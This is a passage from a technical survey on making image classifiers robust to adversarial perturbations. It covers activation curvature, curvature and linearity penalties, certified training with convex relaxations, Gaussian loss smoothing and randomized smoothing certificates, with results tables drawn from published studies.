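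Rice's team found that no standard regularizer worked better than early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that scored best on held-out images. But clean accuracy often continues to improve after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping early can leave the network less accurate on clean images.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained against ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and tested against twenty steps with five random restarts. All figures below are robust accuracies.

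| Dataset | Activation | Training images | Test, last epoch | Gap | Test, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 33.2 points | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 16.1 points | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 points | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 61.1 points | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 58.0% | 21.6% | 36.4 points | 26.3% |
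| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 13.5 points | 25.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a network with SiLU memorizes less than one with ReLU but doesn't resist attacks on new images any better. SiLU shrinks the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 33.2 to 7.2 points, but only because training accuracy falls by 26.3 points. Test accuracy also falls slightly, and with early stopping, ReLU is ahead by 1.7 points.

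The case for low curvature is stronger on CIFAR-100. ReLU loses 7.1 points between its best checkpoint and the last epoch, whereas SiLU loses only 1.5. SiLU is 5.5 points ahead at the last epoch but has almost no lead with early stopping. Low curvature therefore seems to substitute for early stopping rather than add to its benefit.

Singla and colleagues varied curvature within one family of functions by changing β in x·sigmoid(βx), whose curvature is β/2. These are CIFAR-10 results from the last epoch.

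| β | Curvature | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 points |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 points |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 points |

The gap widens with curvature, as hypothesized, but test accuracy also rises. The function with the smallest gap produces the least robust network in the table. With early stopping, the β = 10 version beat ReLU by 0.3 points in robust accuracy and 1.2 points in clean accuracy. The 0.3-point difference is too small to mean much, because the paper reports the final robust accuracy of what seems to be the same ReLU network as 49.25% in one place and 49.47% in another.

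The benefit of low curvature also depends on network size. At the end of training, a SiLU network of width 4 matched a ReLU network of width 15. Among the widest networks, however, ReLU did as well as SiLU.

### A kinked function with the same effect

LeakyReLU returns x for positive inputs and kx for negative ones, so its slope jumps from k to 1 at zero. Because it has no finite curvature, Singla and colleagues use the size of the jump, |1 − k|, instead. When they raised k from 0 (ReLU) to 0.3, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 33.0 to 13.4 points, while robust test accuracy barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.6%. At k = 0.5 the gap was 4.0 points, but robust test accuracy fell to 48.7%.

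All of these functions have a kink, so a continuous slope isn't necessary for the regularizing effect. It isn't sufficient either, because LiSHT, defined as x·tanh(x), is smooth with a curvature of 2, yet its gap on CIFAR-10 was 45.1 points, wider than ReLU's. LiSHT is an odd comparison, though, because it gives the same output for x and −x and so differs from ReLU in much more than curvature.

A simpler reading of these results is that raising k toward 1 or lowering β toward 0 reduces the network's capacity to memorize its training images, and eventually its capacity to learn useful features. LeakyReLU is linear at k = 1, as is x·sigmoid(βx) at β = 0, and a network with only linear activations can compute only linear functions.

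The size of the jump in slope is also a poor proxy for curvature. SiLU's slope goes from about 0 for very negative inputs to about 1 for large positive ones, so its total change is about the same as ReLU's, but the change is more gradual.

### A best value between 4 and 10

The β experiment suggested that too little curvature reduces robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) searched directly for the best curvature using three related functions. The first is Parametric Softplus. Multiplying its slope by x gives the second, x·sigmoid(αx), and multiplying the slope of that function by x gives the third. Their curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α respectively.

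For each function, they adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every integer α from 1 to 50 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The three functions gave clearly different accuracy at the same α, but nearly the same accuracy at the same curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. The peak fell in the same range for a larger network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training.

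This is good evidence that curvature predicts robustness better than α does, at least within this family. It doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of the bend's width, because raising α increases the curvature and narrows the bend in proportion. All three functions also have a slope of 0.5 at zero, so they are similar near zero when their curvatures match.

At a curvature of 7, the best of the three functions reached a robust accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 51.7% for GELU, 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for SiLU. But Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, and the best of 150 single runs will usually score higher than it would if retrained. The broad peak, which recurs across training methods, is therefore more credible than the exact three-point gain over GELU.

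*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar peak for an activation function it presented as new. Apart from a step that clips the input to a fixed range, the function is algebraically identical to Parametric Softplus. It did best at α = 36, a curvature of 9, scoring 52.0% under AutoAttack compared with 49.8% for ReLU. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

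To explain the peak, Yu and colleagues turn from the input to the network's parameters. Consider a weight w that carries an input x to a hidden neuron, and let v be the weight from that neuron to the output. With a squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where z is the neuron's total input and f − y is the error in the prediction. High curvature can therefore make the loss surface bend more sharply, especially while errors are large, and earlier research had linked sharp minima to worse performance on new data. Yu and colleagues measured the typical size of these second derivatives over all parameters and found it lowest when activation curvature was between 4 and 10.

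The formula explains this result only above 4, because below 4 the measured sharpness rises again even though σ″ gets smaller. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness there to networks being too close to linear, and clean accuracy does fall in that range. They took these measurements on networks with ordinary training, so the link with adversarial training is indirect.

### Comparing the explanations with published rankings

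The next table sets curvature beside robust accuracy from three sources: the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 checkpoints of Singla and colleagues, and the AutoAttack results of Yu and colleagues. Training and attacks differ between the sources, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Mish is another smooth function, close in shape to SiLU. (Yu and colleagues list its curvature as 0.362, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

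| Activation | Curvature | ImageNet, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 42.3% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| Mish | 0.64 | – | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| GELU | 0.80 | – | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1 | 41.1% | – | 43.1% |
| Parametric Softplus, α = 10 | 2.5 | 38.7% | – | – |
| x·sigmoid(βx), β = 10 | 5 | – | 51.4% | – |
| x·sigmoid(βx), β = 14 | 7 | – | – | 54.8% |
| ReLU | infinite | 33.0% | 51.1% | 51.4% |

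ReLU comes last on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it beats the smooth functions SiLU and Mish in both studies, so smoothness alone does not determine the ranking.

Lower curvature is not always better. SiLU, which has the lowest curvature of the activations compared, ranks first in the ImageNet column, and Peng's team also found it ahead of GELU on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, it ranks near the bottom.

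An optimal curvature between 4 and 10 predicts most of the CIFAR-10 results, including the order of SiLU, Mish and GELU. It doesn't predict the result for ELU, which has more curvature than GELU but scored 8.6 points lower. It also fails on ImageNet, where Parametric Softplus is closest to the recommended range but scores lowest among the smooth functions.

The training losses may explain why the datasets differ. When Xie and colleagues used the Softplus slope for weight updates on ImageNet, training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.59 and robustness rose, so the smoother gradient helped the network fit its training images. On CIFAR-10, low curvature made the fit worse. Better gradients may help a network that struggles to fit more than a million attacked images. If a network can memorize a few tens of thousands, it may instead need a limit on how closely it fits them, or may only need to stop training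 earlier. This explanation is uncertain because ImageNet training can also overfit. Doubling its length lowered the ReLU network's training loss but also lowered its robustness by 1.8 points.

The stronger training attack on CIFAR-10 probably explains less, since a second PGD step on ImageNet raised ReLU's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Other comparisons are also mixed. Singla and colleagues observe that work after Xie's found a less clear benefit from smooth activations, and they cite robust classifiers from Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2021) that still used ReLU. But according to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), Pang and colleagues found that a smooth activation improved robustness over ReLU.

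Lechner's team tested networks in a simulated self-driving car, which left the road more often with SiLU than with the baseline. The drives included no attacks, so the result reflects ordinary performance after adversarial training, not resistance to attack.

In a broader comparison, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) tried eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10 and concluded that ReLU usually performs best. This is weak evidence for ReLU because the ranking depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, ReLU scored 68.0% and SiLU 38.9%. When the learning rate fell during training, ReLU dropped to 50.7% and Softplus led with 58.9%.

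Dang and colleagues also measured these scores against an attack of only one gradient step, apparently after adding random noise to the test images. Elsewhere in the paper, a ReLU network is 77% accurate under PGD but only 66% accurate on clean images. Accuracy shouldn't be higher under attack if both figures cover the same images, and this casts doubt on the evaluation.

### Making the choice and reading the learning curves

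SiLU remains the first choice for ImageNet-sized datasets, with GELU close behind, although most of the evidence comes from training with one-step attacks for about 100 epochs. None of the studies above tested curvatures between 4 and 10 on ImageNet, so using them there would be an experiment.

For datasets like CIFAR-10, with a multi-step training attack and early stopping, ReLU and GELU are sensible baselines. The next candidate is x·sigmoid(βx) with β between 8 and 20, which covers curvatures from 4 to 10. The gain over ReLU was 0.3 points in one study and 3.4 in the other, so distinguishing a real improvement from random variation requires several runs with different seeds.

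If training must run without early stopping, lower curvature is safer, especially when there are many classes with few images each. SiLU did well in that situation on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, LeakyReLU with k = 0.3 kept ReLU's final robust accuracy and nearly all of its clean accuracy, with less than half the gap.

A defender who plans to verify the network formally also needs an activation function that the verifier accepts. Lechner and colleagues could not use SiLU with their verification method, because SiLU dips below zero before it rises. They used ELU instead, and their smallest robot-navigation network lost about ten points of accuracy even in ordinary training.

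A defender can spot a poor choice of activation by plotting robust accuracy and robust loss for both training and held-out images. If the activation has too much curvature for the length of training, the training and held-out curves separate after the first cut in the learning rate. Robust accuracy on the training images climbs towards 80 or 90%, while robust loss on the held-out images rises. The remedy is to stop training earlier or lower β.

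With too little curvature, robust accuracy on training and test images stays close together and levels off early. At β = 0.5, it ended at 47.0% on training images and 45.2% on test images, and clean accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 84.5% at β = 4. Raising β is the remedy. Because the gap between training and test robust accuracy is smallest when curvature is too low, the defender should compare activation functions by their peak robust accuracy on held-out images.

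## Smoothing the loss surface with penalties and noise

An activation function affects the loss only indirectly. A defender can also smooth the loss directly, by penalizing its sharp bends during training or by averaging it over random noise.

The loss depends on both the input and the network's parameters, and it can be nearly flat in one while bending sharply in the other. For example, a model with one weight w, one input x and the squared loss (wx − y)² has a second derivative of 2w² with respect to the input and 2x² with respect to the weight. With w = 10 and x = 0.1, these are 200 and 0.02. The curvature of 200 matters for robustness because an attacker changes the input while the weight stays fixed. Training changes the weight on fixed data, so the curvature of 0.02 affects how easily it finds a good solution. Most of the methods below smooth the loss in the input, but Gaussian loss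 smoothing, which comes last, smooths it in the parameters.

### Penalizing curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how adversarial training changes the loss. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input fell sharply, so the loss became almost linear around each image.

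The fine-tuned network was more robust, but weak attacks now worked nearly as well as strong ones. At ε = 4, its accuracy was 61.0% against a single gradient step and 56.9% against twenty steps of PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network. When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the image already points towards the worst perturbation, so further steps gain little.

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Computing the whole Hessian for 3,072 inputs would take too long. But the product of the Hessian H and a direction z is approximately the difference between two gradients, divided by the distance h between the points where they are taken:

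$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

Only a few eigenvalues are large, so a random direction would mostly miss the sharp bends. The gradient is a better guide. Its average cosine with the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The resulting method, CURE, therefore adds this penalty to the loss:

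$$L_r=\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|}$$

If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) at a two-pixel image and (0.5, −0.5) a step h away, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The step must not be too small, because a ReLU network's scores show no curvature over a tiny distance, even if they bend sharply a little farther away.

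The penalty takes two gradient computations, whereas a strong training attack takes about ten. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with robust accuracy measured against twenty steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, wide ResNet | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
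| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves 80 to 90% of the robustness of adversarial training, which is good evidence that adversarial training works in large part by lowering curvature. The remaining gap may come from effects that second derivatives don't capture, or from imperfect tuning.

### How a flat loss can hide adversarial examples

A penalty on gradients or curvature can also produce a loss that makes a model look more robust than it is. In a two-class model where the correct class leads by a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 0.27 at m = 1. Multiplying both scores by 200 changes no predictions, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the slope with respect to the original margin shrinks to about 10⁻⁸⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

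The curvature at this image is also practically zero, so a network could reduce the penalty by becoming more confident instead of more robust. An attacker can avoid the flat loss by maximizing the difference between the scores, which doesn't flatten as the scores grow.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their wide network against a hundred steps of PGD, which lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and against a gradient-free attack, which left it at 44.5%. Neither result suggests that the penalty made the network look much more robust than it was.

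An attack can also fail because the loss surface is jagged. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) observed this in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* when they adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the loss near a training image differed from the linear estimate given by the gradient by around 10, and a strong attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%. With four or more steps, the difference was around 0.1, and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

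### Penalizing departures from linearity

CURE compares gradients at only two points, so a bend elsewhere in the attacker's range can escape it. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole range for the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong:

$$V(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

If the loss is 0.2 at the image and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.1, but the loss after the perturbation is 1.5, the violation is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. For any permitted δ, the loss can change by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + V(x). Local linearization penalizes both terms, each with its own weight.

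This inequality would be a guarantee if training computed V(x) exactly. In practice, training searches for the worst δ with a few gradient steps and can miss it. In the example with the multiplied scores, V(x) is very large if an adversarial example lies within the budget, but a search that starts in the flat region has no gradient to follow.

The search seems to need fewer steps than an attack on the loss itself. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two steps and a penalty on V(x) alone kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while one trained adversarially with two steps fell to 0%.

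Qin and colleagues then compared several methods on the same wide network. They used softplus in each because their bound needs a differentiable loss. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The stronger attack tries every wrong class in turn.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Strong attack | Attack on every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
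| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Local linearization | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker of the two attacks but third under the stronger one, so the choice of attack can change which method leads. Local linearization's lead is also fragile. Its best result, 52.8% from a deeper network, is only 0.2 points above that of a published TRADES network with a different architecture, which scored 52.6% under the same attack.

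The method had a clearer advantage on ImageNet. At ε = 4, a ResNet-152 trained with two search steps reached a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with thirty steps, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. Xie and colleagues later beat the 47.0% record with a smooth activation and a larger network. Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, but sampling error of about 1.6 points on each score can't easily explain the 7.3-point gap.

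At ε = 16, local linearization lost its advantage over adversarial training. Both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, but local linearization had a clean accuracy of only 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Making the loss linear over such a wide range may leave the network too little freedom to classify well. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) used a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur during single-step training.

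### A bound on the average loss

All these methods rely on gradient steps that may miss the worst perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem for small perturbations. They allow the attacker to move an image any distance but subtract a cost that grows with the distance. With half the squared distance as the cost, the attacker's best result is

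$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)=\max_{x'}\Big[\ell(\theta,x')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big]$$

Suppose the loss is smooth in the input and its curvature is never more than L. The penalty lowers the curvature by γ in every direction, so if γ exceeds L, the expression in brackets is strictly concave. With L = 3 and γ = 5, for example, its curvature is at most −2. The expression then has a single peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds.

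The argument fails for ReLU networks because their gradients jump, so the gradients have no finite Lipschitz constant L. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard even with the penalty on perturbation size, and they recommend smooth activations such as ELU.

The result for individual images leads to a bound on the average loss under a shift in the data:

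$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_i)+\epsilon_n$$

P₀ is the distribution the images come from, and P is any distribution an attacker might turn it into. W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of changing one distribution into the other. The last term, ε_n, accounts for the trainer seeing only n images. The bound holds with a chosen probability.

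The budget ρ limits the attacker's average cost, not the cost for each image. With ρ = 0.005, an attacker could move every image by 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1.0 and leave the rest alone. The bound covers both attacks. It doesn't show which images are safe, but it does limit the error rate. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so if the worst average loss is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the images can be misclassified.

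Sinha and colleagues concede that ε_n may be too large for security-critical use because it grows with the model's complexity, and they omit it from their plotted certificates. A defender can avoid this term by applying the bound to a fixed set of test images, but the guarantee then covers only those images.

The need for a large γ is also a limitation, because a high penalty keeps the attacker close to the original image. In the MNIST experiment, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images, so the proof did not strictly cover the other 2%. The trained network matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against small perturbations but did worse against large ones. With a smaller γ, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) derives a similar bound for classifiers that add noise to their inputs.

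### A certificate from a curvature bound

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use curvature to certify individual images. Let f be the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, so that an attacker must bring f down to zero. If the curvature of f is never larger than K in absolute value, then for any perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta)\;\ge\;f(x)-\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\|-\frac K2\|\delta\|^2$$

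With a lead of 1, a gradient of length 1 and K = 0.5, the right-hand side stays positive up to a distance of 0.83. The previous section approximated the same distance from the curvature at the image itself, but here it is proved, because K bounds the curvature at every input.

The full method can certify larger radii because it uses the actual function instead of this parabola. It minimizes ½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′) over all inputs x′. As long as the multiplier η is at most 1/K, the squared distance outweighs the network's curvature, much like the attacker's distance penalty in the work of Sinha and colleagues, so the problem is convex and easy to solve. Each value of η gives a lower bound on half the squared distance to the decision boundary, and the method keeps the highest bound. If the solution lies exactly on the boundary, it is the nearest adversarial example for that class, so no larger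 radius can be certified. Among networks trained to have low curvature, this happened for 44% of MNIST test images with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer network.

It is hard to find a small enough K. Singla and Feizi compute it from the activation's largest slope and curvature and the norms of the weight matrices. The bound multiplies these norms across layers, so it quickly becomes too large in deep networks. Adding K to the training loss as a penalty largely solved this for small networks with sigmoid activations. The table gives the mean certified ℓ2 radius on MNIST over 150 correctly classified images.

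| Layers | Ordinary training | With curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.053 |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. When Singla and Feizi added adversarial training, softplus networks with two, three and four layers reached certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% at a radius of 1.58. The best competing methods, which bound the network's output by relaxation, reached about 45%.

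These were small, fully connected networks. By default, Singla and Feizi computed the certificate only against the runner-up class, but another class could be closer, so a complete certificate must take the smallest radius over all wrong classes.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature bound for the whole network is the sum of the bounds for its layers, so it no longer multiplies from layer to layer.

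### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Certified training also minimizes a provable upper bound, in this case on the worst-case loss over all permitted perturbations. To compute the bound, the trainer replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that includes every output those perturbations could produce.

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer. IBP does not track how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP only shows that it lies between −2 and 2. CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, instead describes each neuron by linear functions of the input, so the two neurons cancel.

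Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested five relaxations and found that tighter ones trained worse networks, even though they overestimate the loss less. In the table, tightness summarizes how much each relaxation can certify on one fixed network, and certified accuracy is for convolutional networks trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive | Certified accuracy |
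|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% |

hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so the best network for hBox must do at least as well as the best one for IBP. Training simply fails to find it. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights.

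Their example of a jump is a single neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two straight lines, depending on the input range. For w at or below 0, the line it uses gives the exact bound of 1. Just above 0, CROWN switches to the other line, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. At w = −0.01 the gradient of the bound is zero, so it doesn't show that increasing w by 0.02 would lower the bound to 0.01.

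Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three weighted layers of 100 neurons each. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

The table fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the relaxations differ in many ways. A controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing. They deliberately loosened IBP and added jumps to the bounds while keeping tightness roughly constant. At one level of looseness, certified accuracy was 78.3% with few jumps, 24.9% with 300 times as many, and 11.3%, about chance level, with 1,000 times as many. At a very low level of looseness, the jumps were tiny and did no harm.

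Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but none of their modifications outperformed IBP. For example, removing the jumps from CROWN by always using the same line made the bounds much looser.

### Averaging the loss over random parameter changes

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss that it produces. They replace the loss L(θ) by its average over Gaussian noise added to the parameters:

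$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]$$

They prove that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, even when L has jumps, provided L doesn't grow too fast. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound at w = 0 is 0.54, halfway down the cliff, and its slope is −3.5. The gradient now shows that lowering w improves the bound. Too little noise leaves the jumps in place, and too much flattens the minima that training should find.

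Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE draws random changes ε_i to the parameters, applies each with a plus and a minus sign, and compares the losses:

$$\nabla_\theta L_\sigma\;\propto\;\sum_i\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

If adding ε_i gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the gradient estimate points along ε_i, and training moves the other way. PGPE needs only loss values, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. But each update used 256 loss evaluations, two for each of 128 directions, for networks with thousands of parameters. In one MNIST test, training a small network took 304 GPU-hours and raised its certified accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Using four times as many samples raised it to 94.5% and took 1,192 GPU-hours.

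The alternative, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted parameters. It needs only two samples per update, so it doubles the compute needed for DeepPoly training and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. However, it can miss jumps. In the one-neuron example at w = 0, half of the shifted points have slope 0 and half have slope 1, so RGS gives +0.5 on average, while the true slope of the smoothed bound is −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS has no guarantee for discontinuous losses and justify it by its results.

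The next table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network trained with each relaxation. The same strong verifier certified all the networks, so the figures don't depend on how well each relaxation can certify.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with PGPE | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% | 41.1% |
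| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% | – |

At the small budgets, smoothing reverses the paradox. With PGPE, however, IBP's certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. This drop would be expected if smoothing helps by removing jumps, since the IBP loss has none and PGPE's imprecise gradients only slow training.

At 8/255, the looser IBP relaxation still outperforms DeepPoly. In a five-layer network, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. Continuing to train the IBP network with smoothed DeepPoly gave 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large budgets call for stronger regularization than DeepPoly provides.

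Results for larger networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show how much smoothing itself contributes. MTL-IBP, a leading method, combines IBP with adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 0.3 million parameters | IBP | 54.9% | 45.4% |
| 5 layers, 0.3 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 67.0% | 53.8% |
| 5 layers, 0.3 million parameters | DeepPoly | 65.4% | 53.2% |
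| 5 layers, 0.3 million parameters | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| 7 layers, 17 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 63.2% |

On the five-layer network, DeepPoly beats IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, so the paradox doesn't hold in every setting. Smoothing adds less than two points. A defender who only wants the highest certified accuracy would do better with MTL-IBP on the large network, where DeepPoly takes too much computation to use.

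Comparisons like these also depend on tuning, because each method's settings trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore argues for comparing methods across the whole range of trade-offs. For example, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP and smoothed DeepPoly initialized from an IBP-trained network both reach 88.7% certified accuracy, but MTL-IBP has 97.1% clean accuracy and smoothed DeepPoly has 95.5%.

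## Building a smoothed classifier and computing its certified radius

The certified training methods in the previous section propagate bounds through every layer of a network, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

Let f be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return when the input carries Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ:

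$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194. The guarantee covers perturbations of length about 1, enough to change a single value by its full range or 1,000 values by about 8 grey levels each.

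But the noise points in a random direction, and it typically moves the picture by only about 0.5 along any one direction, including the attacker's. A shift of 0.1 is small even compared with that, so it has little effect on the votes.

### The certified radius

Lécuyer and colleagues gave the first proof that such a classifier is robust. They adapted differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li's team then proved a larger radius using information theory. Both guarantees were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier is always stable somewhat beyond the radius they give. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

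Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every perturbed input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1 at 0.841 and 2 at 0.977. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or 0.53.

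A defender who knows only p_A can set p_B to 1 − p_A, since no other class can have a higher probability than that. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.42 in this example.

The theorem holds for any f, even one that gives random answers.

### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and fix a perturbation δ of length r. The defender knows that A gets a share p_A of the votes around x and needs to show that A gets more than half around x + δ. Since f could be any classifier, the defender has to consider the worst case, which is the classifier that gives A the smallest share around x + δ among all those that give A a share of p_A around x.

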